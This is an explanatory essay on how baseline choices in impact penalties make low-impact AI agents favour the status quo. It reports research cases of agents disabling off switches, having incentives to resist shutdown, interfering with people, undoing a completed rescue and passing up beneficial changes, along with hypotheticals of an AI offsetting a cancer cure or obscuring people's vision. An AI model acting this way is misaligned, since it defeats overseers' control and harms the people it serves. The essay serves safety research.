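# How the choice of baseline in low-impact and conservative AI agents entrenches the status quo

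## What is a baseline, and how can it favour the existing state of the world?

Designers of low-impact and conservative AI agents try to prevent unwanted harm by keeping the agents close to a point of reference, called the baseline. An agent is any program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as one that steers a robot around a kitchen or edits files on a server. The baseline can be the state of the world when the agent was switched on, the course events would have taken without the agent, a body of past data, or a policy already in use. Designers penalise the agent for departing from the baseline, so it departs only when the gain outweighs the penalty.

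An agent that avoids departures from the baseline, whether they are good or bad, will pass up improvements, and under some designs it will also stop other people from making them. Status quo entrenchment occurs when an agent forgoes, blocks or undoes a change its designers would endorse, because the change departs from the baseline.

### A robot, a door and a vase

Most of this work uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns which behaviour earns the most reward. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives a household example. Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door, and a vase stands on the shortest path. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in one time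 step, such as moving one square to the left. The available actions usually include the no-op, which means doing nothing. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and learning means finding the policy with the highest total reward. Later rewards usually count for a little less in that total than earlier ones.

Alice's request might become a reward of 1 for reaching the purple door and 0 for everything else, so the robot loses no reward for breaking the vase. If the route through the vase is a step shorter, the best policy under this reward breaks it. The breakage is a side effect, a change the agent causes that is not part of its task.

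Alice could subtract a point for broken vases, but that would protect only vases. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a robot could ruin many other things in a room, such as the electrical sockets and the walls, and that nobody can list them all. A reward that covers one aspect of the world gives no weight to the rest, so an agent maximising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

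*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises this worry as a theorem. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the reward the designers wrote down includes only some of them. Under fairly broad conditions, an agent that keeps optimising such a reward eventually leaves people worse off than at the start, and the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected attributes can fall far enough.

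Their example is a system that recommends posts. People care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Illustrative starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7 give a total of 16. The highest possible total is 20, with each value at 5. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises those two to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, the total drops to 14.1.

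### Why designers hold an agent near a reference point

Suppose instead that the recommender must keep diversity and well-being at their starting levels. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that when the neglected attributes are fixed and the reward matches people's values at those levels, every gain in the specified reward is a real gain for people, so the outcome cannot fall to 14.1. But two sevens and two ones already use up the budget of 100, so the system cannot move towards 20 either. It stays at 16, above the 14.1 that blind optimisation produces but below the 20 that people could have had.

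This trade-off makes sense only if the starting state is worth protecting, and there are decent reasons to think it often is. Shah and colleagues observe that people have usually been living and acting in a place before a robot arrives, so its condition already reflects what they want. Alice, for example, forgot to mention the vase because it was already intact. Amodei and colleagues argue on statistical grounds that in a world already fairly good by our standards, a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good.

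The most developed version comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026). *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* compares the value people get if nobody deploys the agent with the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In its worked example, a grid of 48 by 48 squares where simulated human activity pulls the state towards a preferred spot, the world without the agent is worth about 7.8 and the unrelated one 0. Of that 7.8, about 4.1 comes from the state people had already reached and 3.7 from improvements they would go on to make. The paper describes its choice of distributions as quite arbitrary, so the exact ratio means little, but the split matters a good deal for the choice of baseline, because an agent that froze this world on arrival would keep the 4.1 and lose the 3.7.

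Marklund and colleagues expect the world without the agent to be better than the unrelated one in realistic cases, and they call the exceptions contrived. That seems right, but it is a weak standard. A city can be far better than a random heap of bricks and still contain much that its residents would like to change. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments, had already warned that doing nothing is a problematic baseline when it leads to an undesirable outcome.

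Designers have put the reference point into agents in three main ways. Impact penalties reduce the agent's reward when it departs from a particular state or course of events. Pessimism is used in agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. Such an agent values each option at the low end of what the evidence allows, which keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a related method, which weakens the learning signal wherever the written reward is likely to be wrong.

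The remaining family, policy constraints, ties a new policy to an existing one, called the reference policy. Developers who train language models on human ratings commonly add a penalty that grows as the model's choices drift from those of the model they started with, because the learned reward is most reliable near the behaviour that people rated. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that such a constraint can prevent reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the written reward and badly on the true one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the constraint also limits how much the policy can learn. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adds that a poor reference policy limits how well the new one can perform, while loosening the constraint lets the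 agent exploit the flaws in its reward again.

### The price of a departure

The logic is easiest to see in impact penalties. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form, slightly simplified here, as:

R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

R_spec(s) is the specified reward in state s, and b is the baseline state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number. The penalty weight λ ≥ 0 sets the penalty for each unit of deviation. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) argued in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* for choosing the baseline and the deviation measure separately, because each can go wrong in its own way. A deviation measure that tracks the angle of every fan blade, for instance, will constantly register large deviations in a room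 with a spinning fan, whatever the baseline.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) explain in *Conservative Agency* that a baseline involves an assumption about the world. Comparing outcomes with the starting state assumes that the world was in a good state to begin with, while comparing them with a world where the agent never acted assumes that events turn out well without intervention.

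Now let the agent choose between making some change and doing nothing. Call the specified reward and the deviation r₁ and d₁ if it makes the change, and r₀ and d₀ if it does nothing. It makes the change when r₁ − λd₁ is greater than r₀ − λd₀, which rearranges to:

r₁ − r₀ > λ (d₁ − d₀)

The agent acts only if the gain in specified reward exceeds λ times the added deviation. Krakovna and colleagues give two examples in which this rule works well. A robot crossing a room gains very little reward by walking through a vase, so the penalty outweighs the gain and the robot goes around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, but the reward for the omelette exceeds the penalty for breaking them.

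What a change is worth to people affects the agent's decision only through the specified reward. Suppose a change is worth 100 to the household but adds nothing to the specified reward, and its deviation is 0.2, compared with 0 for doing nothing. The agent would gain no reward and incur a penalty of 0.2λ, so it refuses for every positive λ, even if the change were worth a million to the household. If a change with the same deviation adds 5 to the specified reward, the agent makes it when 0.2λ is less than 5, which means when λ is below 25.

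Shah and colleagues ran small simulations that match both cases. In one, a robot with a specified reward of zero stood among apple trees beside a basket that already held two apples. Neither of the two agents with impact penalties picked any apples. In another, a toy train would stop unless the robot gave it a new battery. When the reward covered only reaching a door, both agents let the train stop. When it also covered keeping the train running, they fetched the battery only if the penalty weight was small. These outcomes follow almost directly from how the simulations were set up, so they illustrate the rule but give little evidence of how often it would matter in a real house.

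Turner and colleagues report a more extreme case, in test worlds where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, leaving the agent unable to pursue anything else. That loss of ability counted as a deviation of exactly 1, so reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task that way.

Tuning λ, the weight on the impact penalty, cannot make the agent favour a beneficial change that the specified reward leaves out. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ, loosely, as the designers' belief about how wrong the specified reward might be. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe a cautious way to set it, which is to start so high that the agent does nothing and then lower λ until the agent completes the task. They doubt that there is always a range of values that is both safe and useful. Even where there is, the search stops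 once the agent completes the specified task, and at every positive λ the agent rejects the change worth 100 to people but 0 under the specified reward. At λ = 0 it is indifferent to that change. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller discovers a way to capture carbon dioxide as a side effect, at no cost. The controller should obviously do so, but an impact penalty discourages it.

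### Forgone, blocked and undone change

The carbon dioxide and the apples are examples of forgone change. The agent could bring about an improvement but does not, because the specified reward for it is smaller than the penalty.

A penalty for deviating from the baseline can also lead an agent to block changes made by other people. Suppose a housemate rearranges the kitchen, and the baseline is the kitchen as the robot first saw it. If the robot does nothing, the deviation is 0.3. If it can stop the housemate and bring the deviation back to zero, it avoids a penalty of 0.3λ, where λ is the penalty weight. At λ = 10 the penalty is 3, so the robot will give up as much as 3 units of specified reward to stop the housemate. Designers raise λ to make an agent more cautious, but here a higher λ makes the robot more willing to intervene. Researchers call this behaviour interference. Shah and colleagues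 saw a version of it when a penalised robot broke a toy train to keep it in one place.

The agent can also undo its own good work if it is penalised for the same deviation at every step. Suppose it makes the change that earns a reward of 5, which it collects only once. The world is then 0.2 away from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty of 0.2λ per step. Reversing the change does not reduce its specified reward, so the agent reverses it. This is undone change, and it results from offsetting, which means reversing one's earlier actions to return to the baseline. Offsetting can be sensible, as when a robot shuts the front door behind it, but it entrenches the status quo when it reverses the change the task was meant to achieve.

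### Entrenchment and plain caution

Not every refusal is a failure. The robot that walks around the vase also keeps the world as it was, and Alice is glad it does. A refusal is a failure when the designers would want the change, on reflection and knowing what it would do. When nobody can tell what a change would do, the designers may well prefer that the agent leave things alone. In that case its refusal counts as caution, even if the change would have turned out well.

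People show status quo bias, which *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) defines as favouring current conditions over change regardless of whether that is rational. An impact penalty has the same defect when the specified reward does not cover a change, because the agent's calculation then leaves out the merits of that change. Keeping the present state is not a bias when it is the safer choice.

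Recent experiments show that an agent can be cautious without being passive. *RLVP* (2026) penalised specific destructive actions that a program could check for. This cut them to a sixth of their level under training on outcomes alone, while the agent issued more productive commands overall. However, this method requires someone to name the destructive actions beforehand, whereas general impact penalties are meant to cover those nobody thought of.

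*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found a more mixed result with language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Some of the missing favours would presumably have done damage, so this drop is not entirely a loss. Automatic reports of the errors that earlier edits had caused seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours and choose safer ways of doing so.

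The recommender stuck at 16 can also improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a person keeps revising the reward, and the agent holds everything outside it fixed each time, the process converges on the best outcome. If the system first trades diversity against revenue, with the other two attributes frozen, both settle at 5 and the total rises to 18. If it then trades well-being against engagement, the total reaches 20. Each step is as conservative as before, but the frozen attributes change from one step to the next. The method requires an agent that can hold everything else still, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a hard problem, and a person who knows which trade to ask for next.

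## What happens when the baseline is the world as the agent found it?

The simplest baseline, the starting-state baseline, is the state of the world when someone switches the agent on. The b in the penalty formula stays fixed at that state for as long as the agent runs. The formula therefore penalizes the agent for every difference between that state and the current one, including differences that somebody else caused.

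### Learning to return to the start

The idea comes from safe exploration, the study of how a robot can learn by trial and error without wrecking itself or its surroundings. A learning robot needs many attempts at a task, and between attempts a person usually has to put everything back. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained simulated robots to put everything back themselves. They built on a 2012 proposal by Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel, who counted an action as safe if the agent could still reach every other state afterwards.

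Each robot learned two policies. A forward policy attempted the task, such as pushing a puck to a target, and a reset policy earned reward for returning the world to a typical starting state. Before each forward action, the program estimated how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, this estimate is the probability of getting back. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the program cancelled the action and switched to the reset policy. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. On the puck task, the method eventually matched the reward of ordinary training with half as many manual resets.

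This makes sense in a laboratory, where the robot is the main source of change and the engineers want the same starting state for the next attempt. But the method assumes that at least one best outcome is reversible. That was true in another of the grid worlds, which had two equally good goals. The robot could come back from only one of them, so the reset policy steered it away from the other, which did no harm because the reversible goal was just as good. The assumption fails when the task is to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid breaking the eggs, however large the reward.

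### The sushi restaurant

When a robot works among people, much of the world changes without its help. To test what a penalised agent does in that setting, Krakovna and colleagues built a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant on a grid. The belt carries a dish one square to the right after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats the dish if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward of 50 for reaching a goal square, which ends the episode, and loses no reward for moving. It can go left and then down, leaving the dish alone, or it can step into the dish's square, which moves the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

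The researchers trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 meant taking the dish away. For each design, they tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Agents with the starting-state baseline scored 0 under two deviation measures: relative reachability, which measures how much harder other states have become to reach, and attainable utility, which measures how much the agent's ability to pursue other goals has changed.

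Once the customer eats the dish, the agent can no longer reach a state that contains it, so the penalty rises. Suppose the deviation is 0.5 after the meal but only 0.1 if the dish sits uneaten beside the belt. Counting the penalty once for simplicity, the agent compares 50 − 0.5λ with 50 − 0.1λ, and it takes the dish away at every positive λ. That would explain why none of the eight weights helped. The agent with no penalty had no reason to prefer either route, and it usually happened to leave the dish alone. When Krakovna and colleagues kept the same two measures but compared the world with one in which the agent did nothing, the scores came close to 1, so the failure came from using the starting state as the baseline.

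A cruder measure, unreachability, passed the test only because its penalty never varied. The measure equals 1 minus the ease of getting back to the baseline state, where ease runs from 0 (impossible) to 1 (already there). In the restaurant the agent can never restore the exact starting state, presumably because the belt keeps carrying the dish along, so the penalty is 1 whatever the agent does. A penalty that is the same on both routes cannot affect the choice between them, so this agent behaved like the one with no penalty. It would also receive no extra penalty for smashing every plate in the restaurant. In a house with a burning candle, the starting state is out of reach almost at once, and from then on the measure gives the agent no reason to avoid damage.

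Turner and colleagues found the same interference in another scene, where a pallet was moving towards a person and the agent could reach its goal without touching the pallet. Of the seven agents they compared, only the one with the starting-state baseline intervened to stop the pallet. They note that this baseline can penalise even the movement of a clock's hands.

The same incentive can also do good. Krakovna and colleagues put a vase on a similar belt, where it would break at the end, and rewarded agents for taking it off. Agents with the starting-state baseline rescued the vase and left it safe. Physically, the vase and the sushi are in much the same position, since each is heading for an irreversible end. But people want the vase saved and the dish eaten. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs some information about what people want, which a comparison with the starting state doesn't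 provide.

### What a room reveals about its owner

The starting state may supply some of that information, because it usually reflects what people want, but that doesn't mean the robot should keep everything as it is. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019) observe in *Learning preferences by looking at the world* that a chore is a request to change the house. Shah and colleagues designed a robot that treats the starting state as evidence of what Alice wants and then pursues that, even if it has to change the state.

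Their method, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, assumes that Alice was acting for some number of steps before the robot arrived. It also assumes that she was roughly rational: she nearly always took the better action when the difference was large, and chose almost at random when it was small. For any guess θ about her preferences, the robot can then work out how likely she would have been to leave the world in the state it now observes, s₀:

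p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ), summed over every past course of events τ that ends in s₀

The robot looks for the θ that best explains s₀, and adds the reward it implies to the specified reward.

Suppose a vase near Alice's usual path would still be intact with probability 0.95 if she cared about it, 0.4 if she were indifferent, and 0.02 if she wanted it broken. A robot that initially considered these three equally likely, then found the vase intact, would give about 69% to her caring, 29% to indifference and 1% to her wanting it broken. The published algorithm settles on a single best guess instead of assigning a probability to each possibility, but the reasoning is the same.

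The robot can learn only from actions that would have left a trace. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains that if a carpet would show footprints and is still pristine, even though people could have crossed it to reach a goal, they must have avoided it on purpose. If walking on the carpet leaves no mark, its condition reveals almost nothing. The robot also has to know how the world works. Dust settles on a vase whatever Alice wants, so a dusty vase is no evidence that she likes dust, but a robot that didn't know dust settles by itself might conclude that she had gone to some trouble to get it.

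Shah and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, alongside an agent that paid for departing from the starting state.

| Test | Penalty for departing from the starting state | Preferences inferred from the starting state |
|---|---|---|
| Vase near Alice's path | Goes around it | Goes around it |
| Moving toy train | Breaks the train to hold it still | Leaves the train alone |
| Apple trees and a basket, no specified reward | Does nothing | Picks apples |
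| Train that needs a battery, specified reward covers only the door | Lets the train stop | Delivers the battery |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Goes around it | Breaks it |

The apple basket was empty when Alice began and now held two apples, so she must have put effort into filling it. In the battery test, one of the two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the robot concluded that Alice wanted the train to run. It also concluded that she disliked spare batteries, because that explanation fit the evidence almost as well.

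Krakovna and colleagues expected this method to cause interference in changing environments, because it too relies on the starting state. The moving train is a counterexample. Its position kept changing and did not help explain s₀, so the robot attached no value to any particular position. The sushi example might be harder, since an uneaten dish could look like one somebody had deliberately preserved.

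With this method, the robot broke the distant vase because Alice's route never went near it. The vase would almost certainly be intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could infer almost nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. The robot did avoid breaking the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then also considered routes that would have taken her through the vase.

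These worlds were small enough for a program to consider every possible past. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to simulated bodies with many joints, using learned models to simulate backwards from the observed state. From one snapshot of a simulated cheetah balancing on its front leg, the program learned to balance fairly well. The paper also tested a simpler method that rewarded the agent for keeping the state similar to the snapshot, which is close to using the snapshot as a baseline. This did surprisingly well at running, scoring about 12,800 against 7,900 for the full method when given ten snapshots of a cheetah running backwards. The snapshots recorded speeds as well as positions, so the agent probably had to keep moving to stay similar to them.

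The shortcut scored under 10 out of 1,000 at balancing a pendulum, and it failed to reproduce the cheetah's balancing. The full method averaged a little over 300 on the pendulum, but its scores varied enormously between runs. All the snapshots came from programs that had already learned the behaviour, so the assumption that the state reflects somebody's aims was true by design.

### Mess, oxygen and housemates

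Real rooms have many features that nobody chose. Lindner and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess shows that tidying was not worth Bob's time, but a robot's time may be much less valuable, and Bob might be delighted to have a clean room. If he asks for one, the preferences inferred from the mess will not support the request and may conflict with it. Shah and Krasheninnikov would ideally have the robot notice such conflicts and ask about them, but in their experiments they just used a weighted sum of the specified and inferred rewards.

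Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the inferred reward will usually favour the status quo. The method treats the observed state as the end of Alice's efforts, so that state is very likely to receive the highest reward. A robot that starts there therefore has good reason to do nothing. If it arrived halfway through a repainting, it might conclude that Alice wanted dust sheets over the furniture.

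The robot's inferences also depend on how long it assumes Alice has been acting. When it overestimated this time, it still inferred correctly what to avoid, because a vase that survives longer is more likely to be one she protects. But it became worse at inferring what to do. If Alice had collected only two apples in a hundred steps, the robot would conclude that she did not want apples very much. By the same reasoning, a defect that people have put up with for years would look to the robot like one they do not mind, even if they lacked the means to fix it.

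The method infers no preference about features of the world that no one can control. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, for example, but the method would miss this preference because no human effort put the oxygen there. Shah and colleagues consider this a limited problem for household robots but a potentially important one for more capable systems. The method would also infer no wish to keep an incurable disease, and in that case it would be right. A penalty for departing from the starting state would protect both the oxygen and the disease.

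The method also assumes that a single person shaped the state. Lindner and colleagues point out that in any realistic setting many people act at once, each constrained by the others, and they expect this to require new algorithms. Suppose one tenant in a shared flat controls the thermostat and keeps it at 17 degrees. A robot that assumed the whole household had chosen the temperature would conclude that everyone likes the cold. If the other tenants wanted a warmer flat, they would leave less evidence of it because they have less control over the temperature.

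Shah and colleagues suggest separating a person's current task from the conditions they want to preserve while doing it, such as intact vases. People's tasks differ, but many of these conditions are common to everyone, so observing several people could help distinguish the conditions from the tasks. The robot would then preserve the shared conditions while pursuing its own task. This should reduce the bias towards the starting state, though people may also share a condition because none of them could change it.

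### Comparing with the present moment

A related proposal compares the outcome of each action with the state just before that action. A commenter on Vika's online post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) considered this current-state baseline in the case of a car heading for a pedestrian, who will die if the agent does nothing. The pedestrian is still alive, so braking changes the current state less than driving on does.

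An agent with this baseline is penalized for each change only when it happens, so it has less reason to reverse old changes. But it is still penalized when the customer eats the sushi, so it still has a reason to take the dish away.

Alex Turner, the lead author of *Conservative Agency*, replied that the idea was appealing but gave the agent a strong incentive to avoid being switched off. When deviation is measured by attainable utility, shutdown counts as a deviation because an agent that is off can no longer pursue any goals. Suppose an engineer reaches for the switch, and shutdown is a deviation of 1. Letting her switch the agent off carries a penalty of λ, while blocking her hand preserves its abilities and carries almost no penalty. As with the housemate in the kitchen, a higher λ would make the agent resist harder. When the baseline is instead what would happen if the agent did nothing,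 the engineer switches it off there too, so allowing the shutdown carries no penalty.

The size of this incentive depends on the deviation measure. A measure that recorded only furniture positions would register almost no change when the robot powered down, but it would also miss most of the damage a robot can do. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility preservation, compares what the agent could achieve after each action with what it could achieve after a designated baseline action. Its baseline is therefore neither the starting state nor the current state.

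## What happens when the baseline is the world without the agent?

The starting-state baseline fails because the world changes by itself. The inaction baseline addresses this by comparing the actual world with the one that would exist now if the agent had never acted. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) proposed it for very powerful AI in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*. They wanted an AI told to make paperclips to produce a few more and otherwise leave the world much as it would have been without the AI.

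In Armstrong and Levinstein's version, the AI switches on when a signal passes along a wire. Part of the wire runs through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Because the AI might not have started, it can estimate what the world would probably look like if it had stayed off. The penalty grows with the difference between that forecast and the forecast with the AI running. Armstrong and Levinstein cap the task score but not the penalty, so that no success at the task can outweigh an enormous impact.

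Later researchers mostly use a simpler version, in which the agent is present but takes the no-op at every step. This can differ from a world without the agent because, as Lindner and colleagues note, an agent can affect its surroundings just by being there. Armstrong and Levinstein would keep their AI in a sealed box so that nobody reacts to the fact that it is running. Their version is also awkward, because if the AI failed to start, its designers would probably try again.

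### Changes the agent did not cause

The housemate from the earlier example would rearrange the kitchen with or without the robot, so the rearrangement is part of the baseline, and a robot that doesn't intervene has a deviation of 0. If the robot stops the housemate, the kitchen differs from the baseline by 0.3, and at λ = 10 the robot incurs a penalty of 3. With the starting-state baseline, the robot avoided that same penalty by intervening. With this baseline, a higher λ discourages the robot from interfering with what other people do.

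*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) defines interference precisely. With the specified reward removed, the agent responds only to the part of its reward that concerns side effects. If some other policy then scores higher than the baseline policy, which might be doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

Their own method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks within reach, and uses the baseline to filter out tasks that would have become impossible anyway. They proved that this creates no incentive to interfere when every action has only one possible result. In the sushi restaurant, the agent interfered with the dish in every episode without the filter and in none with it. When a neural network estimated the rewards, the filter cut interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode.

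The inaction baseline also leaves room for progress by people, such as the improvements that the simulated people in Marklund and colleagues' work would make.

### Harm already under way

The same rule covers events that nobody wants. Krakovna and colleagues accept that doing nothing can end badly, but they do not count a bad default outcome as a side effect, because the agent did not cause it. Preventing that outcome, however, changes the course of events, so it counts as impact. The formula therefore gives the agent a reason to allow such harms, whether or not it would be responsible for them.

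Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. In the world without the AI, the asteroid hits, so a low-impact requirement would stop a single AI from aiming a laser to deflect it. They suggest using two AIs, each of which calculates one coordinate for the laser on the assumption that the other is switched off. But this helps only with rescues that the designers have planned in advance.

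The baseline can also drift further from what people want. Suppose a river's water quality falls by one point a year, and an agent stops the pollution as part of its job. After one year the river is one point cleaner than in the baseline, and after ten years, ten points cleaner. If the deviation measure tracks water quality, the yearly penalty rises for as long as the river stays clean. The starting-state baseline would have favoured keeping this river as it was, so here the newer baseline is worse. It entrenches a trend, which is good or bad depending on where the trend was heading.

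### Saving a vase and then breaking it

The river agent has a growing incentive to let the pollution back in. Krakovna and colleagues tested for this kind of offsetting with the vase on the conveyor belt. The agent earned a reward of 50 for taking the vase off before it reached the end and broke. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the agent lost no reward for moving. It was supposed to take the vase off and then stay put. An agent with no impact penalty scored 0.98 out of 1.

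With the inaction baseline, many of the penalised agents scored 0. They took the vase off the belt, collected the reward of 50, then put the vase back to break. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline.

Even a tiny penalty can make the agent break a vase it has just rescued. Several of the deviation measures use discounted reachability, which is multiplied by 0.99 for each step needed to reach a state. Suppose the agent has rescued the vase and is three steps from a state in which it is broken. That state's reachability is 0.99³, or about 0.97, compared with 1 in the baseline, where the vase is already broken. The deviation is therefore 0.03 per step. Over 15 remaining steps, at the experiment's smallest penalty weight, λ = 0.1, the penalty comes to 0.045. The agent has already received its reward of 50 and loses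 nothing by moving, so it breaks the vase to avoid this penalty. Raising λ strengthens the incentive.

The agent has no motive to offset the rescue when the measure doesn't penalize reversible changes. Undiscounted reachability depends only on whether the agent could ever reach a state, however long it took. The agent can always put the rescued vase back on the belt, so the broken-vase states remain reachable and the deviation is 0. This works only if the measure ignores gains in reachability. A measure that includes them counts the rescue itself as a deviation, because the agent can now reach states with an intact vase that are unreachable in the baseline.

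The researchers also tested whether agents would disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before they reached their goal. These are the results for the inaction baseline:

| Deviation measure | Vase | Off switch |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | Puts it back | Leaves it alone |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Keeps it safe | Leaves it alone |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | Puts it back | Disables it |
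| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | Keeps it safe | Disables it |
| Relative reachability, gains and losses, discounted or not | Puts it back | Leaves it alone |
| Attainable utility, losses only, discounted | Sometimes keeps it safe | Disables it |
| Attainable utility, gains and losses, discounted | Puts it back | Leaves it alone |

Attainable utility probably succeeded occasionally only because its learning was incomplete. Only undiscounted unreachability passed both tests, and it is a crude measure that treats breaking one plate and breaking a hundred as equally bad. The version of relative reachability that let the agent keep the vase also let it disable its off switch, probably because an agent that stays on has lost no options compared with a baseline in which somebody switches it off. Not penalizing reversible changes has another drawback. A robot could carry every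 book in the house up to the attic without penalty, since it could carry them back down.

The agent broke the vase partly because the specified reward was given once, for the rescue, and nothing rewarded keeping the vase intact. Victoria Krakovna, the lead author, said on the podcast AXRP that she had become less excited about this test. In its first version, the agent repeatedly moved the vase on and off the belt to collect more reward, and she fixed that with what she called a hack. Rewarding the agent for every step with an intact vase would remove the incentive to break it, as long as that reward exceeded the penalty.

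The host, Daniel Filan, objected that nobody could write down all the good consequences of a cure for cancer, and Krakovna agreed that this was difficult. Lindner and colleagues add that an agent which keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to resist shutdown. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting might also lead the agent to ignore the harm it does while pursuing that reward.

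### The cure and the death rate

The medical version of the problem goes back at least to *Low impact*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. The AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky probably wrote it, since both the entry and his *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016) use the example of an AI told to paint all cars pink. In the entry, an AI cures cancer while trying to have as little impact as possible. Many of the patients would have died without the AI, so it keeps the world's annual death statistics where they would have been, which could mean killing as many people as it saved.

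A milder form of the same incentive seems more relevant to ordinary machines. People react to what an agent does, and their reactions are missing from the baseline too. Arbital imagines an AI that paints the cars and then obscures people's vision so they don't notice. Similarly, cured patients go back to work and have children, which they would not have done without the cure. The inaction baseline removes the agent's motive to interfere with what people would have done anyway, but gives it a motive to interfere with whatever they do because of it. This seriously entrenches the status quo, because much of an invention's value comes from what other people later build on it.

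### Closing the door

Offsetting is sometimes what people want. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door of a house to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent can prevent this by spending a step closing the door.

The inaction baseline handles this well. If the agent had done nothing, it would still be indoors with the door shut and the vase intact. A broken vase would therefore count as a deviation at every later step, and a large enough penalty would make it worth taking an extra step to close the door. A baseline that restarted after each action would lose this advantage, because once the door is open, the vase breaks if the agent does nothing more.

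Lindner and colleagues propose distinguishing useful from harmful offsetting by whether the effect being undone was a means to the task or its purpose. The agent should close the door it opened only to get to the shop, but it should not break the vase it was meant to rescue from the conveyor belt. The impact penalty does not make this distinction. If closing the door and breaking the vase each reduce the deviation by 0.2, the agent has the same incentive to do both.

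Naiff and Goel warn that reversing an old change can do severe harm because people may have made decisions that depend on it. Suppose an agent drains a marsh, and over the next ten years a village grows up on the dry land. Flooding the land again would bring the world closer to the inaction baseline, in which there is no village. The penalty for leaving the land dry would probably have grown with every new house, even though the villagers need it to stay dry.

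Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the useful cases. Krakovna first concluded that it was better to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment, because this stopped the agent from putting the vase back. After working on the door example, she and her colleagues recommended running the baseline from the start. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers both and prefers the step-by-step comparison, on the grounds that it does not penalise one action several times.

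### When every action changes the weather

The inaction baseline requires a forecast of a world that never happened, and in many places a small disturbance changes everything that follows. In Armstrong and Levinstein's example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They think serving the apricots should count as low impact, because many trivial things could have swung such an election and nobody could have predicted their effect.

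A deviation measure that compares the actual world with one particular world without the agent would count a different government or different weather as a deviation. If a robot's every movement eventually changes where it rains, every movement produces a large deviation, and only the no-op produces none. Lindner and colleagues call the result an inaction incentive. It matters most when ordinary actions such as walking have these effects. If only firing a weapon had them, the penalty would rarely interfere with useful work.

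Better forecasting makes this worse. An agent that can foresee that its footsteps will alter the weather stands still, while one with a cruder model of the world walks about normally. Arbital adds that designers might miss the problem in training, because the agent may start to notice such connections only once it has become more capable.

If the agent acts anyway, its first movement may raise the penalty to its maximum, where the unreachability penalty stayed throughout the sushi test. Spilling a drum of chemicals would then add nothing to the penalty, and standing still afterwards would not lower it, because the original weather would not return. Arbital describes an AI reasoning that if all the air molecules are going to move anyway, they may as well end up where it wants them.

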